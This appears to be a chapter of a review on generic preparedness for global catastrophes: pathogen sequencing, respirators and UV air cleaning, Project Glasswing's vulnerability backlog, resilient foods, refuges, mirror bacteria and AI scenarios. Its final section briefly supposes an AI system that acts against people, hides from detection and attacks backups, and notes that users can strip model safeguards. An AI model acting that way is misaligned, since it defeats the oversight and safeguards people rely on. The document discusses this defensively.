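Sewage is cheap to collect and covers everyone connected to the sewer, including people with no symptoms, but a human virus makes up a tiny part of it. In a 2025 study, Simon Grimm and colleagues combined sequencing data with infection rates to estimate how much. If 1% of a city's people caught COVID-19 in a week, they estimated, the virus would account for between one sequenced fragment in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion, depending on which earlier study's data they used. Differences in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of that range.

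Cost varies greatly across this range. Suppose analysts want to see 100 fragments of a new virus when one person in 10,000 has caught it that week. They would have to read about 42 billion fragments at the favourable end of the range and about 26 trillion at the other. At roughly $1,000 per billion fragments, one sample would cost $42,000 or $26 million. A city might pay $42,000 every week, but no city would pay $26 million.

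Laboratories can cut the cost by adding chemical probes that pull chosen viruses out of the sample. Grimm and colleagues found that a panel of probes for respiratory viruses made it 24 to 29 times cheaper to detect a virus like the one behind COVID-19 at an early stage. But the panel works only for viruses similar to those it was designed for, and it may make the system worse at finding anything else, so laboratories again face a choice between generic and targeted measures.

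Patients' samples contain much more of the virus. A test that the University of California, San Francisco, validated in 2024 took less than a day and found about 94% of the respiratory viruses that standard tests had found. In 2023, Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues simulated a national network of such tests, with American hospitals serving 30% of the population sequencing samples from emergency patients. They estimated that the network would have a 95% chance of detecting a virus like the one behind COVID-19 by the time 79 people in the country had caught it, and would cost $400 million to $800 million a year. The result depends on the new virus sending people to hospital early. An infection with a long phase without symptoms could spread much further before the first patient arrived.

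#### How much warning this buys

The delay formula can be used to calculate how much time a more sensitive system gains. A system that detects an epidemic when 0.01% of people have caught the disease, instead of 1%, detects it between six and seven doublings earlier. With a doubling time of three days, that is about 20 days. Collecting, sequencing and checking the samples reduces this lead to about 13 days if it takes one week, and to about 6 days if it takes two.

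Monitoring at airports could add to the warning. A modelling study by Guillaume St-Onge and colleagues (2025) found that sampling aircraft wastewater at 10 to 20 well-chosen airports would be enough for a useful global warning system, and that adding more sites brought little further benefit. An American programme that tested arriving travellers for COVID-19 reported one Omicron subvariant a week, and another six weeks, before they appeared elsewhere in the country's surveillance. But it was searching for variants of a known virus, which is much easier than recognising a new one.

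### Protection that does not depend on the pathogen

A respirator filter stops particles because of their size and movement, whatever microbe they carry. An American N95 filter must catch at least 95% of test particles of about 0.3 micrometres, close to the size that gets through most easily. Ventilation and air filters also reduce airborne microbes regardless of species, and ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of almost any microbe, though some resist it better than others. None of these measures protects against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

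There is strong evidence that respirators work as designed, but weaker evidence that they protect people in practice. A large American trial found in 2019 that outpatient clinic staff told to wear N95 respirators near patients caught influenza about as often as staff told to wear surgical masks (8.2% versus 7.2% per season). In a 2013 trial in Beijing hospitals, 7% of staff who wore respirators for the whole shift developed a respiratory illness, compared with 17% of those in surgical masks. Respirators protect people only while they wear them, and hospital staff also catch infections at home. People would have a much stronger reason to keep respirators on in a severe pandemic, so trials in ordinary seasons may understate the benefit.

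Air cleaning requires less effort from people. In 2022, British researchers released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that a type of ultraviolet lamp thought to be safe around people cut the number in the air by 98%. In a hospital in Lima in 2009, about 35% of guinea pigs that breathed untreated air from a tuberculosis ward became infected, compared with 10% when ultraviolet lamps treated the air.

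Ultraviolet lamps have had less impressive results in buildings where people come and go. During a measles epidemic in Philadelphia in 1941, about 13% of susceptible pupils in schools with the lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54% in schools without them. Later school trials found much smaller effects, possibly because children also infected one another on buses and at home. In a 2025 trial in Australian care homes, the rate of respiratory infection was about 9% lower with the lamps, a difference that could have been due to chance. A second analysis of the same trial found a clearer reduction of 12%.

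Even partial protection slows an epidemic before anyone has detected it. Suppose each infected person infects three others about five days later. Cases then double every 3.2 days and grow 14-fold during a 12-day delay. If cleaner air and respirators prevented half of all infections, cases would double every 8.5 days and grow only 2.7-fold over the same delay. Preventing half is optimistic, given the care home results, but the example shows why air cleaning and sequencing are more useful together, because slower growth gives every later step more time.

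### What detection is worth without the capacity to act

In the formula, a day saved on detection is worth the same as a day saved on response, so a planner should pay for whichever is cheaper. After years of investment in sensors, that may well be response. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and companies designed vaccines within days, but Britain gave the first authorised dose of one of them only on 8 December. Two weeks' more warning would have brought that date forward by two weeks at most. The extra warning would have been worth much more to a country with masks in store and a testing system ready to start.

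In software security, detection has improved but response has not. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The company also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, who are often unpaid. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as saying in May that the "relative ease of finding vulnerabilities compared with the difficulty of fixing them" posed a major challenge.

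By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the company had marked 217 as fixed in its public ledger and had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. The article draws on VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which adds that between early September and early November, candidates rose by nearly 12,000 and fixes rose by 15.

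The number 217 is too low as a count of repairs. Anthropic (2026) lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. Its count is higher because its dashboard includes flaws whose maintainers never replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains this difference and notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws. No human has checked most of the 37,966 candidates, so that number is not a count of real flaws.

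The gap remains even on Anthropic's more favourable figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched in May, and 5,087 reported and 629 patched by November. The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled from about 1,500 to 4,460. Over those five months, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

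Some of the reports in that backlog are false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 such reports and found that 19 were not security flaws. He confirmed six as minor flaws. Sorting them all took his time, so poor detection can use up the time maintainers need to handle reports of real flaws.

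A list of unfixed flaws has some value if maintainers can start with the worst. That requires reliable ratings, and Cornelißen cites an analysis in which the model rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The list is also less of an advantage if attackers can find the same flaws, and VulnCheck takes the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding them independently. The harm appears limited so far, since VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. But attackers have had only months to use such tools, and they can exploit a flaw until users install the patch, which can be long after its release.

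Results are much better where there are staff to make repairs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reported that Mozilla, which employs Firefox's maintainers, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing the same model. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. The checking is slow, which limits how many flaws the service can report, but volunteer maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports.

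## Simulations of backup supply, refuges and recovery on a global scale

Nobody has observed a global collapse, so the evidence on surviving one comes from models. Researchers can check parts of these models against experience, such as how much less wheat grows in a cold summer, but they can't check whether countries would keep trading food during a worldwide famine or whether the survivors of a collapse would rebuild an industrial society. Estimates of crop losses therefore deserve moderate confidence, estimates of how many people would eat deserve less, and estimates of effects on the distant future deserve very little.

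The studies also overlap, so an error in a shared assumption would affect many of them. Many of the nuclear winter papers use the same few climate simulations, and much of the work on backup food comes from one non-profit, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED).

### One shortage, several causes

*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews two kinds of shock that could starve much of the world. In one, particles high in the atmosphere block sunlight for years. In the other, farms still have sunlight but lose power, fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Each has several possible causes.

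| Shock | Possible causes | Estimated loss of staple crops |
|---|---|---|
| Darkened skies | Nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption, an asteroid or comet strike | Up to about 90% in the worst year |
| Loss of industry | Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, an extreme solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, a pandemic that keeps workers at home | 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans, 48% for maize |
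| Both together | Full-scale nuclear war | Probably worse than either alone |

The 90% figure comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues. It applies to the most severe war they modelled, which puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Researchers disagree about how readily modern cities burn, and therefore about how much soot a war would produce. Published estimates range from too little soot for any nuclear winter to enough to make one almost certain.

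Planners who doubt that a nuclear winter could happen still have a reason to prepare for reduced sunlight, because volcanoes have caused milder versions of the same effect. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the northern hemisphere enough to ruin harvests in Europe and New England the following summer.

The figures for lost industry come from a 2024 statistical model by Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues. These figures apply from the second year, after farmers have used up their rationed stocks of fuel and fertiliser. The estimated losses in the first year are 15 to 37%. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the effect of losing these inputs by comparing places that use more of them with places that use less. Farmers who suddenly lost their tractors might do worse than farmers who had never had any.

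The probability of losing industry is even less certain than the damage it would cause. Published estimates for a solar storm as strong as the one that damaged telegraph lines in 1859 range from about once in 3,000 years to more than once a century.

### Feeding people until substitutes are ready

The world's food stocks would last about six months if harvests stopped. Feeding 8 billion people for a year would take about 1.8 billion tonnes of grain, more than half of the world's annual cereal harvest. At $250 a tonne, enough grain for a five-year winter would cost over $2 trillion, excluding storage, and buying it quickly would raise food prices for people who are already hungry.

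The fastest alternative is to stop using crops for animal feed and biofuels. Animal feed takes 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses take another 9%. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that growing crops only for people to eat would increase the calories available by about 70% in a normal year. In the worst nuclear winter, diverting feed and biofuel crops to people, together with rationing, careful use of stocks and less waste, could raise the food supply from 15% to 51% of what the world needs.

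In that scenario, Argentina could not feed its own population if it kept producing meat and biofuels as it does now, but it could feed almost four times its population if it used the crops as food.

Governments can prepare for this cheaply by adding a clause to biofuel rules that suspends the fuel requirement when food prices are very high. The rules generally require a fixed amount of fuel regardless of the harvest. American maize used for ethanol in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people, so the clause would provide a food reserve without the need for storage.

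New production would have to supply the rest. Researchers use the term "resilient foods" for foods that people could produce in large amounts during such a catastrophe, and quickly enough to be ready before the stocks run out. Two of the leading candidates miss that deadline:

- **Seaweed** grows in tropical oceans even in simulations of a severe nuclear winter. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that production could reach the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand in 9 to 14 months. Its iodine limits how much people can eat, so much of it would replace animal feed and biofuel.
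- **Protein from bacteria** that live on natural gas could meet 7 to 11% of the world's protein needs after a year, according to a 2022 study that assumed builders worked around the clock.

People would therefore have to rely on feed crops and rationing for most of the first year. Moving cold-tolerant crops closer to the equator and building simple greenhouses in the tropics could also help.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines a harsher case, in which the United States loses all its farming. It likewise finds that gas-fed bacteria are one of the easiest foods to scale up, and concludes that feeding the country seems feasible with some advance warning. The bacteria do not provide complete nutrition, so factories would also have to make more of other foods or supplements.

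Trials are far less advanced than the calculations. Companies already sell bacterial protein, mostly as livestock feed, which shows that the process works but not that anyone could expand it quickly in an emergency. In early 2026, Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED were still running trials of plants grown in chambers under simulated nuclear winter conditions. Until such trials produce results, the crop models rely on data about how plants respond to much brighter light.

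Enough food worldwide would not prevent famine if it stayed where farmers grew it. Rivers and colleagues, in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade*, modelled the 150-million-tonne scenario with and without international trade. With neither trade nor adaptation, the model produced a global famine. Rapid expansion of resilient foods prevented this in many countries, and trade helped further. The optimisation model looks for the best possible use of the available food, so its results are closer to an upper limit on what people could achieve than to a forecast of what they would do. During the much smaller rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, several exporting countries restricted sales to protect their own consumers.

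Resilient foods also don't cover every catastrophe. Protein factories need electricity and spare parts, so they could help after a volcanic eruption but not after a worldwide loss of power. Researchers propose older methods for a loss of power, such as spreading wood ash on fields, using animals to pull vehicles and growing more beans, which fertilise the soil.

### Backup supplies compared with AI safety

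*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares how much a dollar spent on preparing resilient foods helps humanity's long-term future with how much a dollar spent on AI safety research does. They chose AI safety because many people who study existential risk consider AI the largest such risk.

Their model is a form of the expected-value formula in which the loss is a share of humanity's whole future. The benefit per dollar is

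A plan's cost-effectiveness can be estimated as (chance of catastrophe per year × years the plan stays useful × share of the future lost × share of that loss prevented) ÷ cost.

Every input is uncertain, so they gave each one a range of values. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picked a value at random from each range, calculated the result and repeated this 32,000 times. They ran one version based partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and another based on the judgement of Anders Sandberg, a co-author. The table gives the average inputs.

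| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years the plan stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Share of humanity's future lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the plan prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the future lost if world food output falls by 10% | 13% | 0.03% |
| Cost of the plan | $80 million | $40 million |

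As a rough check, multiplying Sandberg's averages for nuclear war suggests that $40 million would save about 0.5% of everything humanity might ever achieve. The survey averages give 1.5% for $80 million.

For AI safety, the model starts from a risk of about 5% that AI destroys humanity's future. It assumes that doubling all research on AI safety would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes, and divides that benefit among 500 researchers. Each researcher costs $6 million over a career and draws in one or two others. The comparison uses money spent after the field has received $3 billion.

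In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) had already applied this method to a long loss of power. Hardening the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion, so they considered a plan for living without the grid that would cost roughly $30 million. About $5 million of this would buy ten long-range shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, enough to put 80% of the world's people within a day's walk of a receiver. The rest would pay for government planning and for instructions, tested on untrained people, for tasks such as treating water and making farm tools.

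One version of this model used a poll of the audience at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. The other again used Sandberg's judgement. The audience's answers implied that the plan would prevent 40% of the long-term loss from a global collapse of industry, while Sandberg estimated 3%.

In the next table, each number is the average value of a dollar spent on preparation divided by that of a dollar spent on AI safety. The percentage is the share of simulations in which preparation did better.

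| Money spent on preparation | Food, survey | Food, Sandberg | Industry, poll | Industry, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) | 5,000 (over 99%) | 20 (99%) |
| Average over the whole plan | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) | 100 (95%) | 0.2 (76%) |
| The last dollar of the plan | 6 (84%) | 4 (93%) | 20 (88%) | 0.05 (50%) |

In Sandberg's figures for the whole industry plan, preparation did better than AI safety in 76% of simulations, but its average value was only a fifth of AI safety's because AI safety had an enormous payoff in a few of them. Someone who decides by expected value should therefore prefer AI safety in this case.

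### Which inputs produce these results

The very high figures for the next dollar come largely from the assumption that an extra dollar's value is inversely proportional to the total already spent. The researchers estimated that less than $1 million had gone into resilient foods and less than $100,000 into preparing for lost industry. The same assumption would give very high figures for the first dollars spent on almost any neglected plan.

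In the survey version of the food model, the most influential input was the share of humanity's future lost when food output falls by 10%. The survey average for this input is over 400 times Sandberg's estimate. The industry model uses the survey's 13% for a 10% loss of industry, which is a different event from a 10% loss of food. In Sandberg's versions, the most influential input was the chance of nuclear war for food and the cost of the plan for industry.

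Denkenberger and colleagues tested how many inputs they had to set to the pessimistic end of their ranges before spending the next dollar on AI safety did more good than spending it on preparation. The food model took three pessimistic inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's, while the industry model took seven and four. But they did not vary the AI inputs in this test. If doubling AI safety research prevented 30% of bad outcomes instead of 3%, every ratio in the table would fall to a tenth of its value. Spending the next dollar on preparation would still do more good in all four versions, but spending the last dollar on it would do more good only in the industry model based on the poll.

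The survey figures come from eight replies to a questionnaire that the researchers sent to 32 people. Two of the replies came from the paper's co-authors. Four respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, which stands to gain if donors fund resilient foods.

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, had three people evaluate *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, and they gave it overall marks of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The lowest came from Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness, whose review appears with the preprint. Bates found it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could remove some 40% of the impact of a nuclear war between great powers. To Bates, the figure seemed to omit the costs of spreading the knowledge and supplying raw materials, and to assume that distribution networks would survive. The researchers agreed in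 their reply that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

Bates also objected to using AI safety as the comparison, arguing that a weak case for AI safety makes resilient foods look good whatever their own merits, and that comparing them with doing nothing would be more informative. The researchers answered that they wanted more money for resilient foods without cutting funding for AI safety.

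Bates also objects that in smaller shortages, resilient foods would help the poor only if they cost less than ordinary food at crisis prices. If they did, companies could make large profits from them and might develop them without charity. This objection is less convincing for very rare catastrophes, since few investors would wait decades for a profit.

ALLFED revised its model after a grant investigator objected that the treatment of one key input favoured its case, and the investigator was satisfied with the change. The remaining evidence supports spending a few million dollars on pilot projects, which would also replace some of the guesses with measurements, but it does not support a precise ranking of resilient foods against AI safety.

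### Refuges and islands

Unlike backup food, which is meant to save billions of people, refuges would save very few, in the hope that they could rebuild. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argues that ordinary risk analysis cannot deal with unforeseen extinction risks because it needs a fixed list of possible outcomes. Engineers face a similar problem and respond with safety barriers, which limit the damage whatever goes wrong. Jebari proposes isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people always inside as a safety barrier for the whole species.

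*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, by Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, also considers refuges in space. These would be expensive, but space agencies could partly offset the cost by combining the refuges with scientific or commercial missions.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, accepts that refuges might look worthwhile to someone who cares greatly about future generations, but doubts that they would add much. Government and private shelters already exist, submarine crews spend months under water, and some isolated peoples have little contact with the outside world. A new refuge makes a difference only if nearly everyone else dies, these other groups fail to rebuild, and the people in the refuge survive and manage to rebuild. Turchin and Green summarise the problem in *Islands as refuges*, saying that most catastrophes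 are either too small for refuges to matter or too large for them to help.

Beckstead's argument weakens the case for refuges against known hazards more than it weakens Jebari's case for refuges against unforeseen ones, because nobody can say how many unforeseen catastrophes would fall into the narrow range where a refuge helps. For the same reason, nobody can show that a refuge is worth its cost.

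Whole countries could serve as refuges at much lower cost, since people already live there. Boyd and Wilson have ranked island nations twice. In a 2020 study of severe pandemics, they compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people on nine criteria covering location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, and the other states scored far lower.

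Their second study, published in 2023, examined catastrophes that darken the sky. They first looked for islands that could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on broader measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu seemed the most resilient.

These societies would need more than food to keep running. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its refined fuel, so its farmers could be left without diesel even if they had plenty of grass. Boyd and Wilson warn that shortages of energy and manufactured parts could still cause a rapid breakdown. A refuge nation therefore needs some of the same preparations as other countries.

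The two kinds of refuge suit different hazards:

| Hazard | Staffed underground refuge | Remote island nation |
|---|---|---|
| Darkened skies | Works while its stores last, but many people elsewhere would probably survive too | Good prospects if it has surplus food and enough fuel |
| Long loss of electricity | Adds little, because extinction is unlikely | Depends on local power and repairs |
| Extremely lethal pandemic | Strong, if each new crew goes through a long quarantine | Strong, if it closes its borders in time |
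| An agent hunting for survivors | Works only while it stays hidden | Poor, because its location is public |

COVID-19 was a limited test of the pandemic row. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* examines China and Western Australia, two very different places that kept infections low for most of the first two years. Both were strongly motivated to keep the virus out. By spring 2022, however, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia had opened its borders, which it could do because most of its people had been vaccinated. In a pandemic without a vaccine, a refuge might have to stay closed for many years.

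### Would civilisation recover?

The Denkenberger models depend heavily on what happens to the survivors. If a nuclear war always ended industrial civilisation, and the only lasting harm was a failure to rebuild it, Sandberg's 7% loss of humanity's future would mean a 93% chance of recovery, and the survey's 42% would mean 58%. GiveWell (2015), an American charity evaluator, published a guess that recovery was significantly more likely than not but highly uncertain, which is compatible with both figures.

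The main reason to doubt recovery is that the rapid scientific and economic progress of the last few centuries has happened only once, and nobody knows how much of it depended on special circumstances. Denkenberger and colleagues say a second attempt could be harder because earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, the climate may be less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years, and survivors might lose much of today's knowledge. If recovery took long enough, a large asteroid or eruption might wipe out the weakened population.

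On the other hand, survivors would inherit metal that was already mined and refined. Unlike the first inventors, they would also know that antibiotics and electric motors are possible. Luisa Rodriguez argued in 2020 that even a collapse that killed most people would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction. One reason is that a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of the population would still leave about 800,000 people. Even if they were too scattered to run a modern economy, they could still have children.

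A rebuilt civilisation could also be worse than the present one. The trauma of collapse might make people more willing to accept a global totalitarian government, or leave them with crueller values. The survey for the food model counted such outcomes as losses. But because its question covered only how far a catastrophe would reduce humanity's potential, respondents could not express the view that a delay in dangerous technologies might be a partial benefit.

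In a 2013 paper on adaptation and recovery, Tim Maher and Seth Baum suggested that survivors might live in small communities, cut off from one another and from trade, so each would need to feed itself and rebuild with what it had. They proposed listing the environmental and social pressures on such a community and looking for ways to make it more resilient to them. This favours tools that people can repair locally and knowledge spread over many places, rather than one well-equipped central store.

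The best-known store for recovery is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic, which holds more than a million seed samples. It has already worked once, after civil war cut an agricultural research centre off from its seed bank near Aleppo. In 2015 the centre began withdrawing the copies it had kept in Svalbard. Its staff grew them in Lebanon and Morocco and later returned new copies to the vault. But they had aircraft, farmland and trained colleagues in peaceful countries, which the survivors of a global collapse might lack.

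The vault preserves crop varieties but doesn't hold enough seed to plant a country. A typical sample contains about 500 seeds, and a hectare of wheat takes roughly 3.5 million. If each seed yielded 30 more and nobody ate any of the grain, a sample would take three harvests to produce enough seed for about four hectares. Survivors in most places would do better with seed from the nearest farm.

Stores of knowledge have a similar weakness. A hard drive can hold a large library, but it is useless without a working computer. Printed instructions hold much less but need no equipment, so they suit the first years better. Neither replaces practice, because someone who has only read about making steel will probably fail many times before succeeding.

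### Mirror bacteria, a hazard that may not end

All these plans assume that conditions eventually improve. A five-year food store covers a five-year winter but only a tenth of a fifty-year one, and it provides almost no protection against a permanent change.

Mirror bacteria could cause such a change. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same form for their main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and scientists think it would take at least another decade.

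In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against trying to make mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules. JCVI, an American genomics institute, says in its statement on the paper that many basic defences in people, animals and plants could fail if those shapes were reversed. Viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also not attack mirror bacteria, which would let the bacteria spread through soil and water. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the paper as a warning of an existential risk to humanity.

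The danger is uncertain because nobody can study an organism that does not exist. Mirror bacteria might grow too slowly to do much harm. But if the warning is right, they would defeat most of the measures in this section:

- Food stores would run out while the bacteria were still in the environment.
- Seeds from a vault would grow into plants that were just as vulnerable as the ones they replaced.
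- An island could keep out infected travellers, but not necessarily bacteria carried by birds, wind or water.
- People in a sealed refuge could survive as long as its systems worked, but might never be able to leave.

Measures that keep producing supplies would last longer than stockpiles. Bacteria that make protein from gas grow in closed tanks, so a country could in principle go on producing food after losing its farms. It would still need healthy workers to run the factories and the gas supply. Respirators and air filters would also work against mirror bacteria, but people would have to use them indefinitely.

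Medicine might give people limited protection against mirror bacteria. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reports experiments on possible treatments and concludes that many existing antibiotics probably would not work. Mirror versions of those antibiotics looked more promising, as did vaccines based on mirror molecules, but these would not save forests or crops across the world.

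This makes prevention unusually important. Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such work. These targeted measures require little sacrifice while no laboratory is close to creating the bacteria. If prevention failed, a generic refuge might still save a few people, but it would have to support them for generations, which no refuge has ever done.

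## Exercises and expert assessments on catastrophes caused by AI

AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and generic measures protect against some much better than others. If terrorists used an AI system to help design a virus, respirators and cleaner air would work against the resulting pandemic as they would against any other. If an AI system set out to defeat people, it might attack emergency stores and backups first. Lists of catastrophic risks usually put both scenarios under "AI".

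No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers have no casualty figures or outage records to study. They rely on expert reviews, early attempts to score how prepared countries and companies are, and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis. These methods can reveal gaps in planning, but they can't measure how much harm a given preparation would prevent.

### Which AI catastrophes generic measures can reach

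The choice of generic measures depends on the condition in which an AI catastrophe leaves people and infrastructure. Four kinds of condition differ enough to need separate responses.

| Kind of catastrophe | Redundancy | Detection | Backup supply | Recovery planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People misuse AI to cause a cyberattack or pandemic | Helps | Helps if the attack spreads slowly enough | Helps | Helps |
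| AI that runs infrastructure fails | Helps if the spare system works differently | Helps if staff can recognise wrong outputs | Helps | Helps if staff can work without AI |
| An AI system acts against people | Helps until the system finds the spares | Essential, but the system may hide | Helps if out of the system's reach | Helps only if people regain control |
| People gradually lose control to AI | Helps if people can still do the work | Hard, because no single day looks alarming | No help | Helps only if people can still change course |

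Misuse is the easiest kind of AI catastrophe to prepare for, because the harm is familiar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists early detection networks, contact tracing and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics as defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and segmented networks and offline backups as defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. All of these have precedents from disasters that did not involve AI, but AI could strain them by making attacks more frequent.

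The American research organisation RAND has run an exercise called Viral Uplift on biological misuse. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting proposals included better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help in any epidemic, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work, which is aimed at deliberate attackers.

When AI that runs infrastructure fails, the physical damage may look like that of an ordinary outage, and a hospital's generator works just as well. Replacing the AI is harder. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a second AI system may be a poor backup. The failure may also be hard to notice. A drop in voltage automatically starts a diesel generator, but a plausible wrong answer from an AI system doesn't trigger any backup. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor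 published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

An AI system that acts against people is an adversarial hazard and, in the extreme case, an example of agency risk. Paper records, manual valves and disconnected backups would keep working if the system could spread through networks but had little control over anything physical. If it also controlled factories and vehicles, it could attack these safeguards too.

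Gradual loss of control may never produce an emergency. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody could take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the result permanent human disempowerment and note that it could happen while people remained alive and even prosperous. Stored food and spare power would not help. The nearest thing to a backup is the ability to do without the AI system, which Sienicki and Sienicki describe in terms of decision rights that people still hold, replacements they could switch to and institutions that can change the arrangement.

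Most of the experts in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* worried chiefly about this slow kind of catastrophe, in which human agency decays as AI takes over more decisions. They were invited essayists, not a representative sample, but if they are right, the standard generic measures do not address the problem they consider most important.

### Why AI policy turned to resilience

Much of the interest in societal resilience comes from doubts about the safeguards built into AI models. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter essay, points out that some developers release models without safeguards, and that users can cheaply remove safeguards from other models. Thieves could also steal a well-protected model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, argues that as training becomes cheaper, more people can build powerful systems, so restricting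 what a few leading companies release protects society less and less.

These are good reasons to expect some harmful uses to get through, but they are not evidence that society can absorb the harm. That depends on the particular measures and how well they work.

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context. Over 100 experts guided their report, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

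If a measure is cause-independent, evidence from other causes should carry over. A company that has restored its computers from offline copies after a ransomware attack has good reason to think it could do so again if an AI system had written the ransomware. Calling measures "largely untested" is therefore a mild criticism when the threat is people misusing AI. It is much more serious when the threat is an AI system that acts against people, because few earlier disasters involved an opponent that could attack in many places at once and learn from each attempt.

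The report's main table of resilience measures also reflects this difference, with rows for biological and chemical attacks, for cyberattacks, and for fake content and manipulation, but none for loss of control. The closest entry, in a row of general measures, is to design systems so that people can keep critical functions going when AI fails.

One reason may be that Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Their evidence dated from before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By late 2026, agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the judgement should be reassessed.

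Spending on resilience is small. Bengio and colleagues mention a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, and British government grants of up to £4 million in total. Private investment in generative AI alone was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to incentives, since the benefits of resilience are spread across society and no single company captures enough of them to justify the cost.

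### Scoring countries and companies

A government that wants to close the gaps first has to find them. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to do this with indicators, meaning measurable stand-ins for qualities that nobody can measure directly. They sort the indicators into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
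- Coping capacity covers what is available immediately after a shock, such as medical stockpiles or the number of security specialists.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as training programmes or rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks. They found several possible improvements, including better stockpiles for health emergencies and more people with cybersecurity skills. But they could not say whether Australia was adequately prepared, because they had no standard for adequate preparation and no comparable scores for other countries.

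The biological half of the trial relied partly on the Global Health Security Index. Researchers still dispute whether that index predicted deaths from COVID-19, and the same doubt applies to its use in the AI framework. For the cyber half, Gandhi and colleagues found no index with sufficiently detailed data.

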